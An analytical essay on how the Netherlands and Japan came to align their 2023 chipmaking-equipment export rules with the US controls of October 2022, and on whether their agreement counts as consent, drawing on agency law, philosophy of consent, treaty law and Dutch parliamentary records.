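# Dutch and Japanese Alignment with United States Chip Export Controls on China

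## The October 2022 controls and the Dutch and Japanese equipment they left out

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each restrict the sale to China of machines that make advanced computer chips. On 7 October 2022 the US government, acting alone, imposed export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Such controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted related rules during 2023. This is usually called "alignment", meaning that the countries have parallel rules under their own national laws, without a public treaty.

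The October 2022 rule restricted American equipment but left out the most important Dutch and Japanese equipment. Who makes which machine therefore partly determines whether the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed freely to a policy that a more powerful ally had already put into force. It also bears on whether their agreement matters to China, which was the target of the American rule and agreed to nothing.

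### What lithography does

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer, one layer at a time. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film of metal or other material, and another machine covers the film with a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. A lithography machine then projects light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the light changes the resist wherever it lands. A developer washes away part of the resist, an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film underneath, and a cleaning tool strips off the remaining resist. Polishing tools flatten the wafer dozens of times during the process, according to CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University that published market data on all these tools in July 2025. The machines account for most of the cost of building a fab, up to 80 percent according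 to Khan and Flynn (2020).

Lithography limits how small a circuit can be. Engineers estimate the smallest feature that a machine can print in a single exposure as

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer, and k is a constant that reflects the difficulty of the process. A manufacturer who wants finer lines can shorten the wavelength or widen the cone. Argon fluoride machines, the more advanced kind of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, use light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). In a dry machine, air fills the gap between lens and wafer. An immersion machine keeps a film of water there. Water bends light more strongly than air does, so the optics reach a higher numerical aperture at the same wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, which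 air and glass absorb, so they work in a vacuum and with mirrors in place of lenses.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | Typical numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry argon fluoride DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm |
| Immersion argon fluoride DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14 nm |

An immersion machine can print much finer patterns than the 50 nm figure suggests. A fab can expose the same layer several times through different masks, each time placing lines between the earlier ones, though this costs more. CSET (2021) judged that the lack of EUV machines kept China from building capacity more advanced than 7 nm, which left everything down to 7 nm within reach of immersion. (Labels such as "7 nm" and "16 nm" name a generation of manufacturing technology, or node, rather than a measured length. Each new node packs roughly twice as many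 transistors into the same area.) A country without EUV therefore relies on immersion DUV for advanced chips. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines from China since 2019, so American requests to The Hague came to centre on immersion DUV.

### What the rule of 7 October 2022 did

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, issued the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). For finished chips, the rule required a licence for China if a chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, at the time a common choice for training AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which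 gives it a score of 4,992.

The rest of the rule concerns the means of making chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release of the same day, gives the production levels at which the US government wanted to stop Chinese manufacturers:

- logic chips, which perform calculations, at 16 or 14 nm or below, where they use non-planar transistors;
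- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at a half-pitch (half the spacing between neighbouring lines) of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, which stores data without power, with 128 layers or more.

To hold Chinese firms below those levels, the Bureau required a licence to export eleven kinds of machine to China. All eleven are deposition tools, such as machines that fill very narrow openings with tungsten or cobalt, and none is a lithography machine. In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a March 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen and Emily Benson explained that the Bureau chose these types of equipment because no foreign substitute for the American technology existed.

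An end-use control covered far more items than the list. Any item under American export jurisdiction needed a licence if the seller knew it would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese fab working at or beyond the three production levels. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. Its 14 nm plants lost access to both the eleven listed machines and general-purpose American tools, while its 28 nm plants lost only the listed machines.

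The Bureau also restricted "US persons", a category that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They now needed a licence to ship equipment to such fabs, help someone else ship it, or service it, even if American export law did not cover the equipment itself. The rule applied to American engineers working for Dutch or Japanese suppliers, whose machines might not be covered.

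The Bureau announced a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs, meaning it would refuse a licence unless there was a special reason to grant it. It promised to judge applications case by case for fabs in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. It expected about 50 extra licence applications a year for the listed machines, compared with 1,600 for the chips, which suggests the equipment list was narrow.

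The equipment controls took effect on the day the Bureau filed them, the limits on US persons five days later and the chip controls on 21 October. The Bureau invited comments only afterwards. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the Bureau said it did this to avoid stockpiling, among other security concerns. The press release states that the Department of Commerce "briefed and consulted with close allies and partners", which is evidence that allied governments knew the controls were coming but not that they accepted them.

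### The stated reasons

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls mainly on military grounds. It argued that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens with AI tools. The Bureau tied these concerns to AI, noting that China intends to lead the world in the field by 2030 and that AI systems depend on advanced chips. It said the controls were broad because civilian and military industry share research and suppliers under Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, so an exporter often cannot tell whether a machine will be put to civilian or military use.

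The controls also appeared to have a broader aim than the military one. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the Bureau connected them at a public briefing on 13 October 2022 with a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, about the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Keeping chips out of missile design is a different purpose from keeping a rival's whole chip industry behind, even if the same licence requirement serves both. An ally could accept the military argument without wanting to preserve an American lead, so Dutch or Japanese alignment does not necessarily mean that either country endorsed both purposes.

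### Why the United States needed the two countries

Khan and Flynn wrote in 2020 that firms from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together held over 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, but the three countries' firms sold different machines. American companies led in deposition and etching but had little presence in lithography. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese firms held more than 99 percent of the market for steppers and scanners, the lithography machines that print patterns on wafers, according to CSIS. Only ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan sold these machines for advanced chips, and only ASML sold EUV machines.

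The division persisted in 2024, when CSET found that Dutch firms took 79 percent of revenue from lithography tools of all kinds and Japanese firms 17 percent, while American firms took 61 percent of revenue from deposition tools. China's one notable lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had 4 percent of the market for i-line machines, a technology already widespread in the mid-1980s.

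Because of these shares, a purely American control had two gaps. One was in lithography, where the October rule did not stop ASML or Nikon from selling immersion machines to Chinese fabs. American firms did not make these machines, so an American export ban could not cut off the supply.

The other gap was backfilling, the sale to China of what American firms could no longer sell. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stayed out of the niches where American firms dominated, because the research would have cost billions of dollars and won them a small, unprofitable share. With American sellers shut out of China, a newcomer could expect to have the Chinese market to itself, and might later use that income to compete with American firms elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China alone would need decades to replace the American machines, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.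 It did not show how it calculated the shorter figure, which is hard to reconcile with its own estimate that rival products would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars to develop. The argument that such help would speed up replacement is still sound. Japanese firms in particular were already established in neighbouring products, and in 2024 they still had 15 percent of the deposition market and 29 percent of the market for dry etching tools.

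The policy needed other countries from the start, but Allen and Benson give two reasons why the United States did not wait for them. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of controls, so a delay would have let them buy more. The US government also wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

Proposals for joint lithography controls were circulating in Washington before the October 2022 rule, and well before The Hague and Tokyo adopted their own controls. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) proposed that the United States and its allies jointly refuse licences for EUV and immersion lithography tools. In the same year the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended bringing Dutch and Japanese licensing into line with American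 policy on the same machines. This history does not show whether the Dutch and Japanese governments acted willingly, but it makes it harder to describe the three countries' rules as independent responses to the same danger.

### American law abroad

The US government could restrict foreign-made machines without anyone's agreement by applying its own export law to them. Two legal mechanisms make this possible.

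A foreign-made good falls under American export law if controlled American parts and software make up more than a set share of its value, called the de minimis threshold. In 2022 the threshold was generally 25 percent for goods going to China. A Dutch machine that sells for €60 million and contains €12 million of controlled American components has a share of 20 percent, so it would fall outside the law. If the US government lowered the threshold to 10 percent, the same machine would need an American licence.

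Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with no American parts can still need an American licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced fab uses American tools, so the rule can cover almost any advanced chip in the world. The US government applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it created new versions for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and it tightened the existing version for 28 Chinese organisations.

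The October 2022 measures on foreign products covered chips but not the equipment for making them, Swanson reported for the *New York Times* in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (2023). The White House instead pressed its allies to pass their own restrictions. The United States extended the measures to equipment only in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In late 2022, then, Dutch law generally governed a Dutch immersion machine with American content below the threshold, unless a US person took part in selling or servicing it.

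This restraint left the Dutch and Japanese governments a real choice about whether to consent. But both had seen in the Huawei case how far the United States could extend its law over foreign factories, and they negotiated knowing it could do so again.

### Why the multilateral route was closed

States normally coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia, keep a shared list of such goods. Each member requires licences to export the listed goods and decides for itself whether to grant them.

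The common list covered a lithography machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or if it could print features of 45 nm or less by the formula given above, with k fixed at 0.35. EUV machines easily meet both tests. Immersion machines, which mattered most for China's next step, narrowly miss both and so were not covered. Their wavelength is exactly 193 nm, and the formula puts their smallest feature at 50 nm because it ignores repeated exposures.

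Changing the Wassenaar list requires consensus. CSIS reported that Russia, which was subject to severe technology controls after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, had made clear that it would veto any reform. In the October rule, the Bureau had promised to replace its unilateral controls with multilateral ones if an international regime adopted them, but Russia's membership made that unlikely to happen through Wassenaar. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes that such difficulties had led some American policymakers and experts to favour smaller groups of like-minded states.

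A control across the whole European Union would also have needed unanimity. But European law lets a single member state require licences for unlisted goods in certain cases, including when they are connected with nuclear weapons or missiles. Allen and Benson suspected that the United States stressed those weapons partly to remind the Dutch government of this power. They inferred this from the text, but American law also gave the Bureau reason to stress weapons of mass destruction, and that alone could explain the wording.

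### From the American rule to the allied ones

National rules were what remained. The sequence took a little under eleven months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States imposes its controls; those on equipment take effect the same day |
| 27 January 2023 | Dutch and Japanese officials reach an understanding with the United States after talks in Washington |
| 8 March 2023 | The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, tells parliament by letter that controls are coming |
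| 31 March 2023 | Japan's economy ministry announces draft controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| 23 May 2023 | Japan issues the final version of its rules |
| 30 June 2023 | The Netherlands publishes its rules |
| 23 July 2023 | The Japanese rules take effect |
| 1 September 2023 | The Dutch rules take effect |

The entry for 27 January has the least public documentation. None of the three governments published a text of what they had agreed, and the first accounts came from unnamed people familiar with the talks. The White House declined to comment when Durbin and Madhani (2023) reported the agreement for the Associated Press in *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*. Its spokesman John Kirby had confirmed only that talks on emerging technologies had taken place. A few days earlier, the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, had said that the matter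 was so sensitive that his government would communicate about it "in a very limited way". Some officials rejected the word "deal" and told CSIS that "understanding" was more accurate because the parties still had details to work out. Allen and Benson attributed the silence to fear of Chinese retaliation.

The evidence for what the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to in January therefore consists of anonymous accounts and the rules that followed. The two agree fairly well. Sources with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the understanding covered advanced lithography and a bar on backfilling. Allen and Benson inferred from the American thresholds that the restrictions would cover EUV and immersion machines. Four months later, ASML announced in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it would need Dutch licences for its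 NXT:2000i and later immersion systems. The inference was close but slightly too broad, because the new Dutch rules did not cover ASML's older immersion models.

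## When agreement given after the fact counts as consent

The American controls had been in force for nearly four months when Dutch and Japanese officials reached their understanding with the United States in January 2023. Consent normally comes before the act it permits. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo gives the example of a traveller who asks to borrow a car to catch a flight. By agreeing, the owner releases the traveller from a duty not to take the car. Taking it may still be wrong for other reasons, perhaps because the owner's family needs it, but it no longer violates the owner's right. It is less clear what the owner's agreement could do if it came after the traveller had driven off.

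The Dutch and Japanese governments had two things to agree to, their own national rules and the American rule. The national rules would apply only to later sales, so the governments' agreement to them came in time, though whether they gave it freely is in doubt. The American rule already bound American staff at Dutch and Japanese companies. Neither government is known to have approved it beforehand, so any consent to it had to be retrospective.

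### Ratification in agency law

The law of agency covers what one person may do on another's behalf, and it has a settled way of approving an act afterwards, called ratification. If an estate agent sells a client's house for less than the client authorised, the client can reject the sale or ratify it. Ratification gives the sale the same effect as if the agent had held the authority all along. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another" (quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*).

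To ratify an agent's act, a client must make "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve it with full knowledge of the relevant events, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*. A client who accepts the low price without knowing that the buyer is the agent's brother has not ratified the sale. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes ratification as a unilateral expression of assent, so the client does not need a new bargain with the agent. This makes the doctrine look promising for the chip controls, where there is no public treaty, because a government could endorse an American act simply by saying so.

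But an ally is not a principal of the United States. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as someone who acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, with the agreement of both. The Dutch and Japanese governments could not instruct the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the October rule under American law and in the name of the United States alone. In a case about an unauthorised advertising text message, a US appeals court applied the Restatement's rule that a company cannot ratify the act of someone who neither was its agent nor claimed to be. Even if the controls also protected the allies from China's military, that would not make the United States their agent, just as a farmer who builds a flood wall on his own land does not become the agent of the neighbours it protects.

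The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted parallel rules rather than ratifying the American one. Ratification applies retroactively to the original act, but the Dutch rules applied from 1 September 2023 and did not cover earlier shipments.

The doctrine is still a useful analogy, because a party must know what it is agreeing to whether or not an agent is involved. Company law also requires that the agreement be free from coercion. According to the Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, shareholders can ratify an agent's disloyal act only after full disclosure and by "knowing and uncoerced assent".

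### Approval of an imposed act

Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) gave later consent a moral role in cases where nobody claims to act in another's name. The paper deals with coercion whose main purpose is the welfare of the person coerced, such as pulling a pedestrian back from an unsafe bridge. People have a presumptive right against such interference, but on Carter's view their consent can remove it. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), a critical reply by Van De Veer, reproduces Carter's condition, which is met if the person explicitly consents beforehand, or if they afterwards explicitly consent or are disposed to do so when asked or on learning a relevant fact.

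Debates about paternalism include the claim that someone can waive a complaint about an interference after it has happened. This claim is also relevant to the chip controls, although they are not paternalistic, since the United States did not restrict Dutch and Japanese suppliers for their own good. Critics have called the claim incoherent because, in their view, consent concerns what is happening or will happen. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replied that consenting to an act means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that people can do this after the act as well as before.

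Chwang separates consent from gratitude. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, not knowing that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it, the owner can be glad of the result and still demand payment for the ruined belongings. Similarly, a Dutch minister could welcome the effect of the American controls on China's military and still object that the United States had restricted ASML's staff without asking. People also consent to things they do not want, as when they go along with a friend's choice of restaurant, so Dutch or Japanese reluctance is weak evidence that consent was missing.

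A more damaging objection is that the imposed act may produce the later approval. If a scientist brainwashes people into approving of what he did to them, their approval doesn't justify it. But parents also instil the values that later lead their children to approve of their upbringing. According to Koenig's summary, Carter answers that nobody would consent to being indoctrinated, so indoctrination violates a right whatever the victim says later. Chwang looks at how the act leads to the approval. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, while the pedestrian on the bank can look at the bridge and judge for himself.

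The American rule could have led to allied approval in a good way or a bad one. If American officials explained the rule by sharing intelligence about Chinese weapons programmes, and Dutch officials examined it and found it convincing, the Dutch were in the pedestrian's position. But the rule also gave the US government a strong reason to press its allies, because it created an opening for backfilling. Chwang's distinction does not rule out approval that comes from such pressure, since a government that yields to a threat may reason well about the consequences of refusing and decide to avoid them. A test of consent must therefore cover the options a government had as well as its reasoning.

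Once ministers adopt a rule, they must defend it in parliament, whatever their reasons for adopting it. Their later statements of support are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than anything they said or did before October 2022.

### Hypothetical consent

A defender of the American approach might say that the allies would have agreed in advance if there had been time to ask them properly. Ronald Dworkin gave the classic objection to such arguments in *The Original Position* (1973), where he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was responding to John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and social position.

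In one of Dworkin's examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes abandoning the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. He may well have accepted the proposal before the game, but this only draws attention to its fairness. If he can show that it is unfair, his imaginary agreement gives him no further reason to comply. Another of Dworkin's cases is closer to alliance politics. A player might have given in to a rule if someone had insisted on it, only because he badly wanted to play. That is no reason to hold him to the rule when nobody asked him to accept it.

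Dworkin made an exception for a doctor who gives a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient, where it matters that the patient would have agreed. That exception does not apply here because the Dutch and Japanese governments were able to answer, and the US Department of Commerce said it had consulted close allies. The Bureau's fear of stockpiling may have justified short notice, but having a reason to act without the two governments' consent does not mean they consented.

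Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a larger role for hypothetical consent but reaches the same result for cases like this one. Treating unconscious patients as they would have wished respects their deep commitments. In other cases, what matters is who has the last word, as when a daughter keeps the salt from her father for the sake of his health. If he insists that the decision is his, it is irrelevant that he would decide differently under other conditions. Enoch is writing about persons, but a state's authority over its own export law is plainly also a matter of who has the last word.

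One could also defend the controls without appealing to consent. *Monstrous Impersonation* (Pope, 2005) advises policymakers to stop straining to show that people have "consented" to restrictions imposed for their own good, and to weigh the benefits against the lost liberty. A similar weighing might show that the chip controls are good policy, but it would not show that anyone agreed to them.

### Coerced treaties and informal understandings

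International law sets a high bar for calling an agreement coerced. Article 51 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (text in FCDO 1980) denies legal effect to consent obtained by threatening a state's representative, for instance by threatening to ruin a negotiator who will not sign. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state procured it "by the threat or use of force" in violation of the UN Charter.

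Neither article mentions economic pressure. The conference that adopted the Convention addressed it in a separate United Nations text, the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which says that states must have "complete freedom" when they conclude treaties. A United Nations document records that the conference adopted this declaration as part of its Final Act, so it stands outside the Convention and does not make any treaty void. The United Nations' *1970 Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* recalls a duty to refrain from economic coercion that is not limited to treaties. But that duty concerns coercion against a state's political independence or territorial integrity, so pressure over one licensing policy may fall outside it.

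Under article 45 of the Convention, a state that discovers an error or fraud and then accepts the treaty, expressly or by its conduct, can no longer invoke that defect to invalidate it. The rule does not extend to coercion under articles 51 and 52. This makes sense because a state still under threat may keep complying for the same reason it signed.

These rules settle very little about the January 2023 understanding. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", and none of the three governments published such a document. Article 52 could void the understanding only if it was a treaty, and even then economic pressure alone would not bring it under that article. Either way, the Dutch and Japanese controls rest on national law, which each country can change. The controls could be valid and still result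 from pressure that most people would call coercive.

### Four tests

Whether the two governments consented is thus a question of fact and degree. The law and the philosophy together suggest four tests.

Agreement counts as consent only if it comes from the party whose consent is needed. ASML's willingness to follow a restriction is therefore not the consent of the Netherlands, and the Dutch government cannot consent on behalf of Japan, let alone China, which is a third party to the arrangement.

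For later agreement to count as consent, the party giving it must have known what it was agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that people consent to an act under a certain description. A patient who agrees to a cancer examination has not agreed to the same procedure as part of a drug trial. Likewise, an ally that accepted the military case for the controls did not thereby agree to preserve an American lead, or to whatever the United States may add to the controls later.

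For later agreement to count as consent, the party must also have been able to refuse without unbearable harm. Suppose a wholesaler tells a shopkeeper to stop stocking a rival's goods or lose her supply. She can refuse if ten other wholesalers would serve her, but refusing may close her shop if this one supplies nearly everything she sells. Hard bargaining alone does not rule out consent. Dworkin accepted that a player who insists on a rule as a condition of playing does not coerce the others. The chip case is harder because the United States could have extended its own law to foreign-made machines. If a Dutch minister expected that, refusing would not have seemed a way to keep ASML's sales free of control. Adopting a Dutch rule would then show that the minister preferred Dutch licensing to American licensing, but not that the minister wanted the restriction.

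Finally, the party must have acted on reasons of its own. If a neighbour asks a man to stop burning leaves and he stops because the smoke harms his asthmatic son, the reason is his, even though the request prompted him. If he stops because the neighbour has threatened to block his drive, the neighbour supplied the reason. Loyalty to an ally falls between these cases. A government that depends on an alliance for its defence has its own reason to keep it strong, but that reason is hard to separate from fear of what the ally might do if disappointed.

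A government can pass one of the last two tests and fail the other. John Locke imagined a man who is carried asleep into a locked room and wakes beside someone he has longed to see. He is glad to stay, but he could not leave if he wanted to.

### When pressure and conviction are both present

Gerald Dworkin observed in *Paternalism* (1972) that almost any law has several kinds of justification, and that later supporters may find sufficient reasons for it that differ from the original ones. A security argument published in 2023 may therefore justify a rule without explaining why a government adopted it.

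The explanation depends on whether a government's own reasons were sufficient, meaning that they would have led it to adopt the rule without any pressure. As a simple model with invented numbers, suppose that a control's drawbacks have a weight of 10, and that a government adopts it once the considerations in favour weigh more than that.

| Own security reasons | American pressure | Decision under pressure | Decision without pressure |
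|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | Adopt | Adopt |
| 12 | 11 | Adopt | Adopt |
| 6 | 6 | Adopt | Do not adopt |
| 2 | 11 | Adopt | Do not adopt |

Every row looks the same to an outside observer, who sees an ally that faced pressure, cited its security and adopted the control. Proof of pressure does not rule out that the ally's conviction also mattered, and an ally can sincerely make a security argument without being convinced enough to adopt the control on its own. In the second row, either pressure or conviction would have been enough by itself, so the government resembles the man in Locke's example who willingly stays in a locked room.

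The third row is the easiest to misjudge, because the government would not have acted on its own but its agreement may still be genuine. People freely sell houses they would have kept without a good offer. If the pressure was mild enough to resist, the government consented, but its decision is poor evidence that the danger from China was enough by itself to justify the controls.

A government might have had enough reason of its own to control the newest immersion machines but not the older ones, or to act in 2025 but not in 2023. Asking what each government would have done without pressure helps explain why it adopted its rules. This does not rely on hypothetical consent, because both governments did adopt rules. The best evidence is conduct that pressure does not easily explain: steps taken before any American request, departures from what the United States wanted, and controls kept in place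 after the pressure eased.

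## The reasons The Hague and Tokyo gave in official documents

The Dutch and Japanese governments both justified their 2023 rules by citing the danger that advanced chips would help build weapons. Neither wrote that it was acting at the United States' request. Some of their reasoning dates from before October 2022, so there was not yet an American rule for them to match.

### The Dutch framework of December 2020

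On 23 November 2022 a committee of the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, asked the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, for a letter about export controls on chip technology. She replied on 1 December with a confidential annex and a public text, which the Tweede Kamer published as *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). In it she disclosed that the cabinet had adopted a special framework for such exports on 18 December 2020 and had informed the house in confidence that same day. The framework has three goals:

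- to prevent Dutch goods from contributing to unwanted end use, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
- to prevent unwanted strategic dependence;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

Schreinemacher called national security the starting point for all three, but only the first is about weapons. She explained that the ordinary rules for goods with civilian and military uses were inadequate for chips, which are in everything from refrigerators to military equipment. Dutch companies also hold a crucial position in the industry, so the cabinet wanted to consider that position, its value to the European Union and the geopolitical situation, as well as the risk of misuse.

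Suppose a Chinese fab that makes chips for cars wants to buy a Dutch machine. Under the first goal, officials would ask whether the Chinese army could also use the chips. Under the second, they might worry that European carmakers would come to depend on the fab. The goal of technological leadership could be a reason to block the sale or to allow it, since the sale might help a Chinese rival learn from the machine but would also bring in money for Dutch research.

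The framework therefore did not commit the cabinet to the controls of 2023. Schreinemacher wrote that officials weigh each case separately and that how they do so can change over time. But by the end of 2020 the cabinet had decided that chip exports were a security matter, and its concerns were partly economic. It could want to keep the Dutch lead in lithography without sharing Jake Sullivan's goal of maintaining the American lead.

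The public has only the minister's account of what the cabinet adopted in 2020. Her account is probably reliable, because she cited the parliamentary paper through which the house had learned of the framework, and members who had seen that paper could have contradicted her.

In the letter, Schreinemacher also described the American rule of October 2022, without endorsing it. She wrote that it affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. Her government mainly wanted to clear up uncertainty for those companies and was talking to the United States about limiting unforeseen effects on fair competition.

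### What ministers told parliament during the talks

On 12 December 2022 the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported an agreement to restrict exports of chip technology to China. Hammelburg and Sjoerdsma, members of parliament for the liberal party D66, asked whether the cabinet had agreed to this and, if so, why it had not told the house. *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma* (2022) contains their questions and the government's answers of 20 December.

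Schreinemacher and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, replied that they could not discuss confidential talks with partner countries. They promised to inform the house of any policy changes and added that none were at issue "at this moment". They declined to speculate on whether China might bring a trade complaint against the Netherlands as it had against the United States, but noted that the Netherlands makes its own assessment on export control. When members asked what security risks the country would have run without an agreement, and whether the restrictions were proportionate, the ministers listed the three goals again and referred to a confidential briefing on 8 December.

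Dutch and Japanese officials reached their understanding with the United States 38 days after these answers. The ministers may have been strictly truthful, because the cabinet could still have been undecided, or could have considered an agreement in principle less than a change of policy. But nobody could have learned from the public answers that a decision was so close. The same confidentiality covered whatever the United States was asking for, so the fact that the Dutch papers mention no American demand is not evidence that there was none.

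### The letter of 8 March 2023 and the order that followed

Schreinemacher announced the new controls on 8 March in another letter, which the Tweede Kamer published under the same title, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). The cabinet had concluded, "given the technological developments and geopolitical context", that national and international security required more control over certain chipmaking equipment. She argued that as chipmaking technology advances, exports can have a greater effect on security, even exports of equipment that had not needed a licence before. She did not identify a particular development that made licences necessary in 2023 but not in 2020.

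She also wrote that the Netherlands had discussed the security of these exports with international partners, and that these talks, too, showed that some additional national controls were necessary. This is the closest she came in the letter to acknowledging an American role, and it can be read in two ways. The partners may have persuaded Dutch officials with evidence about Chinese military programmes, or the talks may have shown that the partners would not accept a refusal. Only in the first case would the Dutch have judged the danger for themselves, as Carter's pedestrian does when he looks at the unsafe bridge.

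The letter names Russia, which could block a common control as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but does not name China or the United States. Schreinemacher also reworded the framework's goals slightly. The explanatory note to the final order, which she signed on 23 June, differs from the letter. The Staatscourant, the government gazette, published the order and the note as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023).

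| Goal | Letter of 1 December 2022 | Letter of 8 March 2023 | Note to the order of 23 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted end use | Military deployment, weapons of mass destruction | The same | Advanced military applications, weapon systems, weapons of mass destruction |
| Dependence | Unwanted strategic dependence | Unwanted strategic dependence in the long term | No mention; refers only to other long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies |
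| Leadership | Dutch technological leadership and Western standards | Dutch technological leadership | Not given as a goal |

The ministers still listed "Western standards" on 20 December, so the phrase disappeared in the weeks when the understanding with the United States took shape, but the timing doesn't support a strong conclusion. Leaving out "Western" made the text sound less like a measure against a rival bloc, which fits with the government's decision to avoid naming China.

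European law can explain the change in the June note. It lets a member state control unlisted goods only for reasons of public security or human rights, so defending the order as a way to keep Dutch companies ahead would have invited a legal challenge. The cabinet may still have had economic goals, even though the note left them out and emphasized weapons.

Eppink, a member of parliament for the party JA21, asked Schreinemacher why she had not named China in March. She answered in writing on 11 April that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral (Eppink and Schreinemacher, *Vragen van het lid Eppink*, 2023). Officials judge each application separately, looking at the product, its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination. Schreinemacher never used the word "China" in her answers, though several of the questions were about it.

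Schreinemacher's own list of criteria shows that the destination still matters under country-neutral wording. The rule does not name a target country, but officials consider the country when they decide on a licence. Eppink suspected that this would make every licence subject to international bargaining. Schreinemacher denied it and wrote that the Netherlands would judge each application nationally and on its merits. She also told him that the order would have no end date, though a minister could withdraw it if it was no longer needed.

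When the order appeared on 30 June, she gave the press the same reason: "We've taken this step on national security grounds." The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) adds that the country bears an extra responsibility because of its unique position in the field. A small state could hold this view without prompting, but it is also convenient for an ally under pressure, because it bases a Dutch duty on the same position that led the United States to press the Dutch.

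### What the Dutch intelligence services wrote about China

In her December letter, Schreinemacher listed the government's threat assessment and intelligence service reports among the sources that officials consult about licences. She and several other ministers had presented the assessment to parliament three days earlier in a joint letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). The general intelligence service (AIVD), the military intelligence service (MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) wrote the assessment.

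The English summary of AIVD, MIVD and NCTV's *Threat Assessment State-sponsored Actors 2* (2022) lists as a key message that the Netherlands increasingly faces open and covert threats to its economic security. The full Dutch text, *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2*, is much more specific. It calls China a valued partner in many fields and also the greatest threat to Dutch "knowledge security", meaning the protection of sensitive knowledge and technology. It describes Chinese cyberattacks on companies and universities, as well as legal methods such as takeovers, investments and academic cooperation.

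The services connected this activity to military aims. China wants armed forces equal to any in the world by 2049, and its army is acquiring modern equipment and applying new technologies such as AI and quantum technology. China seeks much of this knowledge in Western countries because they still lead in it. The services saw a strong overlap between what China wants and what the Netherlands is good at.

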